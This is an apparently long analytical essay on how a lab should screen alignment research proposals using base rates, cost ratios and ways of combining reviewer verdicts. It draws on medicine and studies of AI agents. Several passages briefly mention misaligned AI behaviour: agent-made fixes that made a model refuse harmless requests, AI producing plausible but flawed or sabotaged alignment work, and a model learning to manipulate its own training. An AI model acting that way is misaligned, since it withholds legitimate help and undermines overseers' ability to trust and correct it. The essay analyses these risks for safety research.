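Whether a technique counts as working can depend on which benchmarks are used to judge it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single prompt injection benchmark to improve. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out benchmark from the main study, but only 2% and −12% on two others.

The base rate also depends on who proposes the ideas and whether they can learn from earlier attempts. In two longer runs, agents worked for a week on larger models and tried to reduce ten failures at once. Chen and colleagues report how many submissions improved all ten and how many passed every check for side effects, but not how many did both. Their counts still set limits:

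| Model | Submissions scored | Improved all ten failures | Passed every check | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 340 | 116 | 267 | 43–116 (13–34%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 227 | 141 | 137 | 51–137 (22–60%) |

These rates don't describe fresh ideas, because the agents could see earlier scores and reuse one another's code, so many submissions were presumably variations on something that had already worked. The side-effect checks also mattered. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions had made it refuse harmless requests more often, and the best of them scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner. Without that check, a lab would have mistaken a model that refuses too much for a great success.

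By contrast, the human researchers had one attempt each and no feedback. When Chen and colleagues gave 30 new teams of agents one human idea each as a starting point, those teams did about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction. This suggests that an idea that fails as first written may not be a bad place to start, and that the base rate for single attempts could be much lower than for projects with months to adapt. It doesn't show that the human ideas were good, because the agents were free to abandon them.

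Earlier filtering also raises the base rate. The 28 researchers each chose the failure they were most confident of fixing, and a second expert reviewed every idea and could reject it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which the human baseline was four of the most promising existing methods. Both pools therefore differ from a set of unfiltered proposals. A lab can also misjudge which source is better, since the AI-written ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* looked stronger than the human ones until researchers carried them out.

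Drug development is a useful comparison because companies have recorded thousands of outcomes. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, though estimates vary with the period and the disease. Among drugs that reach the final large trials, closer to one in two do. The base rate rises because the earlier stages remove many of the failures.

The 10% figure shouldn't be applied to alignment. A drug entering human trials has already been through years of laboratory and animal testing, while an alignment proposal may be a two-page description of something nobody has tried. Companies also drop some drugs for commercial reasons, and approval requires passing several successive trials.

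### Putting a range on the base rate

A lab that can't name one base rate can still work with a range. First it has to decide what counts as working and which pool of ideas it is screening, since the same ideas had a base rate of 13–67% under one standard and 3–20% under another. Then it should allow for chance. If four of the 30 human ideas worked, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%. If 20 worked, it runs from 49% to 81%. So even a lab whose proposals came from the same kind of researchers could only place the base rate between 5% and 81%. The real uncertainty is larger, because ideas for the same failure tend to succeed or fail together. For example, all five reward-hacking ideas failed, which is weaker evidence than five failures on unrelated problems would be.

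The lab's own trials will narrow this range faster than other people's. If it tests 50 proposals drawn at random from its pile and five work, the interval for the base rate is about 4% to 21%. At a base rate of 4%, a technique has a 31% chance of working if B approves it and a 9% chance if A does. At 21%, those chances are 73% and 38%. The draw has to be random because proposals that reviewers liked will usually succeed more often than the rest.

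There is also a way to estimate the base rate without running new trials, if the lab already knows a reviewer's error rates. The share of proposals that the reviewer advances is a mixture of correct and mistaken approvals:

$$\text{share advanced} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{share advanced} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

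Reviewer B advances 95 of 1,000 techniques, so the estimated base rate is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 10%. If B's false-positive rate were 8% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop to under 4%. A reader study with 62 duds measures B's false-positive rate only to within about 5 points, so the true base rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20%.

The lab should recalculate the predictive values at both ends of its base-rate range. If it would make the same decision at each end, it doesn't need a better estimate.

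### Reviewers change when most proposals are duds

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but this doesn't seem to be true of people. In laboratory experiments where people search images for a target, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, where cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, in which cancer was common. The readers in the clinic missed a much higher percentage of the cancers.

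The most likely explanation is that people raise their threshold when they expect few positives. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) describes an experiment designed to separate decisions from perception. Observers judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line, and their answers shifted strongly when one answer was correct more often than the other. Their reproductions of the line's length did not clearly shift, although the evidence for no effect was weak. A visual illusion shifted both the answers and the reproductions. Base rates therefore seem to change what people decide more than what they see.

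A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should advance a technique when it is more likely than not to work, which means raising the threshold when fewer techniques in the pool work. With a d′ of 1.6, such a reviewer would advance 79% of working techniques if half the pool worked, but only 28% if a tenth did. Raising the threshold this way reduces total mistakes but loses many more working techniques, so it is a poor choice for a lab that minds losing a good technique more than wasting a trial.

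The radiology evidence is mixed. In the laboratory-effect study by Gur and colleagues, radiologists performed better in the clinic than on a test set, although cancer is much rarer in the clinic. This is compatible with Evans and colleagues' result if their readers mainly changed their thresholds, since a stricter reader misses more cancers but also recalls fewer healthy women, and so isn't necessarily a worse judge overall. Computer-aided detection in the clinic, which Soh and colleagues suspect, could also explain Gur's result.

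No one seems to have looked for a prevalence effect among reviewers of research proposals, who read arguments instead of searching images. If the effect exists there, a test set enriched with working techniques will make reviewers look more sensitive than they are on the usual mix of proposals. An AI reviewer that judges each proposal in a fresh session can't notice how many earlier proposals wouldn't work, so it may be less affected unless the prompt mentions the base rate.

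Suppose that B, after months of reading mostly duds, becomes stricter, moving along the same ROC curve until its sensitivity falls from 50% to 35%. B would now let through about 2% of duds instead of 5%. At a base rate of 10%, the share of B's approvals that work would rise from 53% to about 65%, so a lab that looked only at its trial results would think B had improved. But the lab would now lose 65 of every 100 working techniques instead of 50.

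## Pricing a wasted trial against a lost technique

For every 1,000 candidates, the stricter reviewer, B, saves the lab about 26 wasted trials compared with A but rejects 15 more working techniques. The choice between them depends on the *cost ratio*, which is the loss from rejecting a working technique divided by the loss from advancing one that doesn't work. B is the better choice only if this ratio is below about 1.7.

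### The break-even rule

Take the loss from advancing one dud as the unit. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the cost ratio, $S$ the reviewer's sensitivity and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{expected loss per candidate} = \pi(1-S)\,r + (1-\pi)F$$

The first term is the chance of losing a working technique times the cost of losing it, and the second is the chance of wasting a trial. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* likewise calculates the expected cost of a statistical test from the probabilities and costs of errors.

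A is the better choice when A's expected loss is below B's:

$$\pi(1-S_A)\,r + (1-\pi)F_A < \pi(1-S_B)\,r + (1-\pi)F_B$$

Collecting the terms in $r$ on one side and dividing by $1-\pi$ gives

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times r > \frac{F_A-F_B}{S_A-S_B} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} = 0.875$$

The lab should therefore follow A if the odds that a technique works, multiplied by the cost ratio, exceed 0.875.

| Base rate | Odds of working | Follow A if the cost ratio is above |
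|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 87 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 7.9 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 2.0 |

A lab doesn't always need a good estimate of the base rate to use this rule. The results for the human safety ideas are consistent with base rates from 5% to 81%, and the break-even cost ratio falls from 17 to 0.2 as the base rate rises across that range. A lab that puts its cost ratio above 17 should therefore follow A at any base rate in the range.

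If finding a working technique is worth $V$ and a trial costs $k$, rejecting one loses $V-k$, because it would have needed a trial too. Advancing a technique that doesn't work loses $k$, so the cost ratio is $V/k - 1$. At a base rate of 10%, A is the better choice if finding a working technique is worth more than about nine times the cost of a trial.

The lab could also ignore both reviewers and reject everything or test everything. At a base rate of 10%, the losses per 1,000 candidates, in wasted trials, are:

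| Cost ratio | Reject everything | Follow B | Follow A | Test everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **50** | 70 | 365 | 900 |
| 3 | 300 | **195** | 390 | 900 |
| 8 | 800 | 445 | **440** | 900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,045 | **560** | 900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,045 | 1,360 | **900** |

Rejecting every technique is best when the cost ratio is below 0.9, and testing every technique is best when it is above 54. Following the wrong reviewer can be worse than using no reviewer, since rejecting everything is better than following A below a ratio of 4, and testing everything is better than following B above 17.

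### Thresholds, slopes and net benefit

The same reasoning applies to a single technique. If it has a probability $p$ of working, rejecting it has an expected loss of $pr$ and advancing it has one of $1-p$. Advancing is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r} = \frac{k}{V}$$

This cutoff is the *threshold probability*. At a cost ratio of 8, it is 11%. People often find a probability easier to state than a ratio, and each can be calculated from the other. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 10% is judging a missed cancer to be nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

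The rule also picks the best point on a reviewer's ROC curve. Making the threshold slightly more lenient is worth it as long as the curve is steeper than

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi r}$$

so the best operating point is where the slope equals this value. With bell curves of equal width, the slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of a technique that only just passes. That was 3.9 for B and 0.45 for A. At a base rate of 10%, B's threshold would therefore be ideal for a cost ratio of 2.3 and A's for a ratio of 20.

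At a ratio of 8, neither A's nor B's threshold is close to ideal. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 and the best threshold for that ratio would advance 77% of working techniques and 19% of duds, for a loss of about 360 per 1,000 candidates, compared with about 440 for A or B. A lab that can adjust its reviewers' thresholds should do so before spending much time choosing between reviewers.

Medical researchers often report *net benefit* instead of expected loss:

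$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates and $p_t$ is the threshold probability. The last fraction equals $1/r$, so it converts the number of duds into the number of working techniques whose loss would be equally bad. At a ratio of 8, A's net benefit is 90 − 360/8 = 45 working techniques per 1,000 candidates, and B's is 44.4. Net benefit always ranks the options in the same order as expected loss.

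A *decision curve* plots each option's net benefit against the threshold probability, and is mainly useful for settling disagreements about that threshold. At a base rate of 10%, A has the highest net benefit of the four options for every threshold between about 2% and 11%. If one member of a lab would test anything with a 3% chance of working and another wants at least 10%, they should both follow A and don't need to agree on a threshold.

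### What a trial costs

Each of the four-month projects behind Baig and colleagues' benchmark needs one or two researchers and can use up to $60,000 of computing. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, four months of full-time work costs about $104,000, so a trial that uses its whole computing budget costs about $160,000 with one researcher and $270,000 with two. (The hourly rate was for a few hours' work, so it may be too high for a long project.)

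With the cheaper of these trials and a base rate of 10%, A is the better choice if a working technique is worth more than about $1.5 million. This threshold rises to about $14 million at a base rate of 1% and falls to about $500,000 at 30%.

Review is far cheaper than a trial. At the same rate, a ten-minute review like those in TASTE costs $25. Reading 1,000 proposals would cost $25,000, less than a sixth of the price of one trial. Even a full day's reading per proposal would add less than 1% to the price of a trial, so labs that run trials like these can afford to review proposals far more carefully than ten minutes allows.

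The comparison reverses in Chen and colleagues' own trials. Their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, or at most $6 for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. The half-hour of training adds about $2 if a GPU rents for $4 an hour. A ten-minute human review meant to avoid a trial would cost about three times as much as the trial itself.

Review saves money only if it costs less than the price of a trial times the share of candidates it rejects. Reviewer A rejects 55% of candidates, so a $25 review by A loses money unless a trial costs more than about $45, even if A never rejects anything good. A lab with $8 trials should test everything or use an AI reviewer that costs a few cents.

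Many trials fall between these extremes. One five-day run of agents on weak-to-strong training cost Anthropic about $18,000. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model than the ones in their main study. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. For failures that appear only in long runs, they suggest training a model to predict whether a technique will work before anyone pays for the experiment.

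The value of a working technique is much harder to estimate than the price of a trial, because it depends on what would happen if the lab rejected the technique. Suppose a technique is worth 20 trials, but there is a 75% chance that another lab will soon test it and share the result. The lab then loses only about a quarter of the technique's value, or five trials, by rejecting it. The cost ratio falls from 19 to 4, and at a base rate of 10% the better reviewer changes from A to B. The loss is also smaller if other techniques already fix the same failure. When a failed trial teaches researchers something, the lab loses less than it spent on the trial.

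### When the number of trials is fixed

We have assumed so far that the lab can run as many trials as it is willing to pay for. Often it can't, because of the shortage of researchers that Wen and colleagues describe. If the lab will run 95 trials regardless, following B saves no money. The loss from a dud is then the slot it takes from another technique that might have worked.

The lab should then try to find as many working techniques as possible in the slots it has. Suppose it picks at random from the techniques its reviewer advanced and, if there are slots left over, fills them at random from the rejected ones. With 1,000 candidates and a base rate of 10%, it can expect to find:

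| Trials the lab can run | Working techniques found, following A | Working techniques found, following B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 26 |
| 95 | 19 | 50 |
| 200 | 40 | 56 |
| 300 | 60 | 61 |
| 450 | 90 | 70 |

B is better up to about 310 trials, and A is better beyond that, regardless of how bad a lost technique is relative to a wasted trial. Even someone who considers a lost technique a thousand times as bad should follow B if the lab has only 95 trial slots.

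Most of B's advantage arises because the reviewers give only yes-or-no verdicts, so A approves 450 techniques without ranking them. If A ranked them, its top 95 would include about 47 that work, nearly as many as B's 50. A lab with few trial slots should therefore ask reviewers for scores and test the techniques that score highest. The number of slots then sets the threshold, so the lab should choose reviewers by how well they distinguish techniques that work from those that don't.

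A lab that is short of trial slots may also be short of money. The last technique to get one of B's 95 slots has about a 30% chance of working. At $160,000 a trial, one more slot would be worth funding if a working technique is worth more than about $550,000. A lab that values each success at $10 million and still turns away techniques like this one should try to fund more trials.

### How much error drug trials should tolerate

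Drug regulators face a similar choice. The usual standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which rate would do the least harm to patients. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the standard, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the standard.

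An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. They assumed that half of the drugs entering a trial work and that the rest do nothing except cause side effects. They put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on US figures for the adverse effects of medical treatment, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). For the harm of rejecting a good drug, they used the severity of the disease:

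$$\text{severity} = \frac{\text{deaths} + \text{years lived with disability}}{\text{deaths} + \text{people living with the disease}}$$

They also counted harm during the trial, both to the patients taking a useless drug and to everyone waiting for a good one. They then chose the number of patients and the approval threshold together, to minimise the total expected harm. Four of their 25 diseases show the pattern:

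| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio | Best false-positive rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 10.1 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 7.0 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These designs follow the same slope rule as the reviewers' thresholds. For pancreatic cancer, the cost ratio of 10.1 gives a threshold probability of 9%, so the model approves a drug with more than a 9% chance of working, even if it is probably useless. For prostate cancer, the threshold probability is 58%. Unlike a lab choosing between two existing reviewers, a trial designer can improve discrimination by enrolling more patients. The prostate trial has a d′ of about 4.3 and the pancreatic trial only 2.8, because waiting for a larger trial does more harm when the disease is more deadly. All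 four designs would approve over 98% of the drugs that work.

The pancreatic figure is probably too high. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the loss from rejecting an effective drug as the entire burden of the disease, as if the drug would cure it, but their trials are designed to detect a modest effect. If a good drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the effective severity would be 0.07. In their results, the best false-positive rate is 4.5% for a type of pneumonia that has that severity and is also rare. That rate is still above 2.5%, but far less than ten times as high.

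The method has had some influence. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes it as a way to set significance thresholds based on what patients would accept. But the first design approach the FDA proposed in its guidance on Bayesian trials was still to fix the false-positive rate, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

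The calculation is a reason not to use one threshold for every kind of alignment failure. A technique is worth testing at lower odds of success if it targets a severe failure with no known remedy than if it targets a mild one that labs can already fix.

### Relying on a dud

When a regulator approves a bad drug, patients rely on it and are hurt. Once a lab has to decide whether to rely on a safety technique in a released model, its position is more like the regulator's, and the difference in harm between its two possible errors may be far greater. Rejecting a good technique may mean only a delay or a second-best method, while accepting one that doesn't work leaves a hidden fault in the model.

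Suppose that relying on a technique that doesn't work is 20 times as bad as leaving out one that does. Releasing a technique is then worthwhile only if the chance that it works is above about 95%. Suppose also that 80% of the techniques that passed their trials really work, and that A and B judge them with their usual error rates. A's approval would raise the chance that a technique works to 90%, which is below the threshold, while B's would raise it to 98%. The same lab could therefore be right to follow A when choosing what to test and B when choosing what to release.

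### The case for sensitive reviewers

The best-known argument for leniency comes from philanthropy. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's total impact and make up for many failed projects. A funder who accepts a 10% chance of success has a cost ratio of at least 9. If 10% of the candidates work, a ratio of 9 is just enough to favour A.

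Karnofsky adds that a funder looking for hits will sometimes back ideas that contradict conventional wisdom and some experts. A specific reviewer may be especially likely to reject such ideas. Suppose that five of the 100 working techniques are each worth 100 times as much as any of the others, and that B gives each of those five only a 10% chance of advancing. B still advances half of the working techniques, but only 17% of their total value. If A advances 90% of both kinds, it leads B by 73 percentage points in value, compared with 40 in sensitivity, and the break-even cost ratio at a 10% base rate falls from 7.9 to 4.3. Nobody has measured whether reviewers of alignment proposals miss the most valuable ideas more often than the rest, so this part of the argument is a guess.

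A second argument is that false negatives do more harm if timelines are short, meaning that very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work that has to happen very fast. If so, a lab that wrongly rejects a technique may have no time to come back to it, and others may not rediscover it soon enough to help.

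But short timelines also reduce the number of trials a lab can finish. In two years, a researcher can complete only six four-month trials, so each failed trial uses up a sixth of them. When people are the bottleneck, this favours picking the most promising techniques. The argument for leniency is stronger when trials are quick or can run in parallel.

### The case for specific reviewers

In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a demanding way to screen ideas. Christiano proposes an alignment method, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned model. If there is one, Christiano changes or drops the method without waiting for an experiment, because a method can succeed on today's models and fail on much more capable ones.

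This disagreement is mainly about the base rate, because the two sides define "works" differently. Far fewer of the same ideas will pass if a technique has to hold up in every plausible future than if it has to improve some benchmarks on a current model. Rejection also does little harm when someone works on paper and can revise their own idea the next day, but much more when the idea belongs to someone else, who may abandon it.

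Other researchers worry about flawed work that looks right. John Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), argues that AI systems are more likely to cause disaster by producing plausible but mistaken alignment work that people accept than by deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith argues that developers can try again if bad research spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, but may not get a second try if it leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a model is safe.

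In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this worry as AI agents take over more alignment research. Training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Errors can also add up across studies. If ten papers all suggest that a model is safe but share one false assumption, someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but in alignment research the correction may come only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

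These are mostly arguments about the decision to rely on a technique, and a lab could accept all of them and still be generous with trials. They bear on screening only if some of the duds that get a trial go on to pass it and end up in use. If a dud has a probability $q$ of doing so and the resulting harm is $D$, the expected cost of advancing it is not $k$ but

$$k + qD$$

Suppose a lab's cost ratio is 50, which strongly favours A at a base rate of 10%. If 5% of advanced duds slip through ($q = 0.05$) and each does as much harm as 200 wasted trials ($D = 200$), the expected loss from advancing a dud rises from 1 wasted trial to 11. The cost ratio drops to about 4.5, and B becomes the better choice. At the same $q$, B is better whenever $D$ exceeds about 107. For a catastrophe, $D$ could be in the millions, and then even a tiny $q$ would justify strict screening.

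The choice therefore depends mainly on how reliable the later checks are. Someone who trusts them can treat a dud as a wasted experiment. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt them, including that people who must quickly review large amounts of AI-generated research will miss more errors. A lab that follows A has 450 sets of results to check instead of 95, so a lenient first screen may itself raise $q$.

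Stricter screening isn't a reliable remedy, though. Bowkis and colleagues list judging which research directions are worth pursuing as a task where human judgement is systematically flawed. If the most dangerous duds are the ones that look convincing, B may approve them as readily as A does. B's false-positive rate of 5% is an average over all duds, and the rate for convincing ones could be much higher. In that case, the lab would lose good techniques by following B and get little protection against the most dangerous duds.

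### Finding out what people disagree about

The choice of reviewer depends only on the odds that a technique works, multiplied by the number of wasted trials that would be as bad as losing a working one. Two people can therefore prefer the same reviewer while disagreeing about both numbers. Suppose one thinks that 1% of techniques work and that losing one is as bad as 80 wasted trials, while the other thinks that 10% work and that losing one is as bad as 7.3. The product is 0.81 for both, so both slightly prefer B. If a batch of trials then showed that 10% of techniques work, the first person should switch to a firm preference for A, while the second should still slightly prefer B.

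A lab can expose such differences by asking each person, before anyone discusses a particular proposal, what share of the pool they expect to work and how low a chance of success would still justify a trial. Trials can settle a disagreement about the first number. People can still disagree about the second after any number of trials, because it depends on what a success is worth and what happens to ineffective techniques that pass. It also helps to ask whether their minimum would change if approval meant using the technique in a released model. Someone who requires a 5% chance of success for a trial and 95% for release may agree with a colleague who seemed far more cautious but was thinking only about release.

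## Combining reviewers who err in opposite directions

A lab can ask both A and B for a verdict on every proposal instead of choosing between them, since reviews take few resources compared with most trials. It then needs a rule for combining the verdicts, especially when they disagree.

### Two weights for each reviewer

Counting votes gives every verdict the same weight, although some are stronger evidence than others. A's yes multiplies the odds that a technique works by 2.25 and A's no multiplies them by 0.17, while B's yes multiplies them by 10 and B's no by 0.53. If the two reviewers make their errors independently, meaning that A's verdict doesn't help predict B's once it's known whether the technique works, the lab can multiply the odds by both of these likelihood ratios.

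Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each reviewer $i$, with sensitivity $S_i$ and false-positive rate $F_i$, then has one weight for a yes and another for a no:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{S_i}{F_i} & \text{if reviewer } i \text{ says yes} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-S_i}{1-F_i} & \text{if reviewer } i \text{ says no} \end{cases}$$

With a base rate of $\pi$ and a cost ratio of $r$, the lab should test a technique when

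$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i w_i > \log\frac{1}{r}$$

Engineers call this the *Chair–Varshney rule*, after the two researchers who published it in 1986, and use it to merge the yes-or-no decisions of several sensors. In medicine, *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies it to the outputs of several detection algorithms in a study of sepsis in newborns.

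| | Weight of a yes | Weight of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | +0.81 | −1.79 |
| Reviewer B | +2.30 | −0.64 |

The strict reviewer's yes and the lenient reviewer's no have the largest weights. Their other verdicts are weak evidence, because the lenient reviewer approves many techniques that don't work and the strict reviewer rejects many that do.

The rule requires each sensor's error rates, the base rate and the costs of the two errors (*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, 2025). A lab that can't agree on the base rate and the costs can instead cap the share of duds it tests and find as many working techniques as possible under that cap. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), the rule is optimal only if the error rates are fixed and known and the errors are independent. Even then, it is optimal only among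 rules that combine yes-or-no verdicts, which leave out how much a reviewer liked each proposal.

### What to do when A and B disagree

For 1,000 proposals at a base rate of 10%, independent errors would give these results:

| Who says yes | Working techniques | Duds | Chance of working | Worth testing if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 18 | 71% | 0.4 |
| Only B | 5 | 27 | 16% | 5.4 |
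| Only A | 45 | 342 | 12% | 7.6 |
| Neither | 5 | 513 | 1% | 103 |

The last column is the number of duds divided by the number of working techniques. The best rule depends on the cost ratio. Below 0.4, it is to reject everything; from 0.4, to require both reviewers' approval; from 5.4, to follow B; from 7.6, to accept either reviewer's approval; and from 103, to test everything.

Following A alone is never the best rule here, because it would mean testing proposals with a 12% chance of working while rejecting others with a 16% chance. A different base rate would change these percentages but not their order, because it multiplies all four odds by the same amount.

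The two middle rows would swap places, though, if B's false-positive rate were 8% instead of 5%. A proposal that only B liked would then have a 10% chance of working, while one that only A liked would still have a 12% chance. Following A alone would be best at some cost ratios, but following B alone would never be best. Few labs could measure B's false-positive rate precisely enough to tell which order is right.

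A and B disagree about 419 of the 1,000 proposals. When they disagree, their verdicts nearly cancel out, so the lab knows little more about the proposal's chances after reading both reviews than it did before.

Adding a second verdict therefore reduces the expected loss only modestly. At a cost ratio of 3, requiring both approvals lowers it from 195 wasted trials per 1,000 candidates with B alone to 183. At a ratio of 20, requiring only one approval lowers it from 560 with A alone to 487.

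### Third opinions, quorums and averages

Reviewer C finds 65% of working techniques and lets through 25% of duds, which makes C worse than a random mixture of A and B. But C can still be useful as a tie-breaker. If C decides the 419 cases on which A and B disagree, the lab will test 78% of the working techniques and only 12% of the duds. A majority vote among all three gives exactly the same results, but as a tie-breaker C reads fewer than half of the proposals. At a base rate of 10%, the Chair–Varshney rule also leads to the same decisions for any cost ratio between about 2.9 and 11.6. Above 11.6, a yes from B should override a no from both A and C.

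The value of graded scores is even greater. Suppose A and B give scores instead of verdicts, and their impressions follow the equal-width bell curves with independent errors. If the scores are on the same scale, their average has a d′ of

$$\frac{d'_A + d'_B}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1.53 + 1.64}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.25$$

The best possible weighting would do no better to two decimal places, because A and B are almost equally good judges. At a base rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 8, the options compare as follows:

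| Rule | Working techniques tested (of 100) | Duds tested (of 900) | Loss, in wasted trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require both approvals | 45 | 18 | 458 |
| Follow B | 50 | 45 | 445 |
| Follow A | 90 | 360 | 440 |
| Accept either approval | 95 | 387 | 427 |
| Let C settle disagreements | 78 | 110 | 290 |
| Average A's and B's scores, with the best cutoff | 86 | 108 | 221 |

A single reviewer of similar ability with the ideal threshold would lose about 360. A lab therefore gains more by adjusting one reviewer's threshold than by adding a second yes-or-no verdict, and much more by collecting scores from both reviewers.

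Averaging can mislead because reviewers use scales differently. If A scores proposals higher than B by a constant amount, this raises every average equally when both score every proposal, but it gives A's proposals an unfair advantage when the two reviewers split them. A reviewer who uses the whole scale also has more influence on the average than one who gives everything a 3 or a 4. Dividing each reviewer's scores by their own spread removes that problem.

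Majority voting can fail badly when all the reviewers lean the same way. In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) studied groups whose members have the same error rates and err independently. A larger group becomes more accurate on both positive and negative cases only if the share of votes required for a positive decision lies between the members' false-positive rate and their sensitivity, and a majority often falls outside that range.

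For example, suppose a panel has nine reviewers who each find 35% of working techniques and let through 2% of duds, much like B after months of reading mostly duds. A majority would find only 17% of the working techniques, half as many as each reviewer would alone. If two approvals were enough, the panel would find 88% and let through 1.3% of the duds. Errors are never fully independent, so the real figures would be less impressive, but a panel of strict reviewers should still not require a majority to approve a trial.

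Votes can also give bad reviewers too much influence. Ralf Kurvers led a 2016 study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors. *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the study, reports that groups outperformed their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. The groups followed either the majority or the most confident doctor, and neither rule accounts for how accurate each doctor is. If B had to vote with two people who were guessing, the majority would still find 50% of the working techniques but would let through 27.5% of the duds instead of 5%. The Chair–Varshney rule avoids this by giving a guesser's votes zero weight, as long as the lab knows who is guessing.

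A and B pass Kurvers's test in the sense that matters, because their d′ values are close. Their shares of correct verdicts, 63% and 91%, differ so much only because their thresholds differ.

Pooling also makes a proposal's fate depend less on who happens to read it. A dud has a 40% chance of getting past A and a 5% chance of getting past B. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) found that pooling five experts' decisions by majority vote reduced variation in sensitivity by 52% in breast cancer diagnosis, 54% in skin cancer diagnosis and 41% in fingerprint analysis. Specificity and strictness also became more consistent.

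### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These calculations need independent errors, and reviewers' errors rarely are. Some duds are convincing to almost everyone. Of the 45 duds that B approves, A would approve 18 if their errors were independent. Suppose instead that A approves 40 of them, and that nothing else about either reviewer changes:

| Who says yes | Working techniques | Duds | Chance of working | Chance if errors were independent |
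|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 40 | 53% | 71% |
| Only B | 5 | 5 | 50% | 16% |
| Only A | 45 | 320 | 12% | 12% |
| Neither | 5 | 535 | 1% | 1% |

A proposal that both reviewers approve now has a 53% chance of working, the same as when we know only that B approved it. A's approval adds no information because A approves about 90% of B's choices whether they work or not. Each reviewer has the same error rates as before, so measuring them separately would not reveal the problem. Even a modest overlap is enough to cause this, since the correlation between their verdicts on duds is only 0.23.

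Reviewers can also miss the same good ideas. If B misses all ten of the working techniques that A misses, accepting every technique that either reviewer approves finds no more working techniques than following A alone, and it adds 27 duds. Following A alone then becomes the best rule for cost ratios between about 9 and 51. Whether to ask B therefore depends on whether B ever approves a working technique that A rejects.

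Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging too. If A's and B's impressions had a correlation of 0.5 among working techniques and among duds, the d′ of their average would be 1.84 instead of 2.25. At a cost ratio of 8, the loss would be about 300 wasted trials instead of 221, which is still less than with one well-adjusted reviewer.

Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to be a serious problem when AI agents do alignment research. They are writing about how to combine research results into an estimate of whether a model is safe, but their three sources of correlation apply to reviewers as well:

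- AI agents may share weights, training data and training methods. If developers trained them with the same reward model (a model that scores their outputs), they will have inherited its biases.
- Human reviewers have biases in common.
- A whole field can share an assumption, a method or a way of framing the problem.

Mixing people with AI models reduces the first kind of correlation but may do little about the third. If everyone wrongly believes that a benchmark measures deception, both people and models will approve techniques that merely improve scores on it.

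Bowkis and colleagues make two other points that show why the correlations are hard to measure. Errors can be linked across a group even when every pair looks independent, so checking reviewers two at a time isn't always enough. The links can also change suddenly. They give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every study that assumed this was impossible would fail together, and so would the judgement of every reviewer who relied on that assumption.

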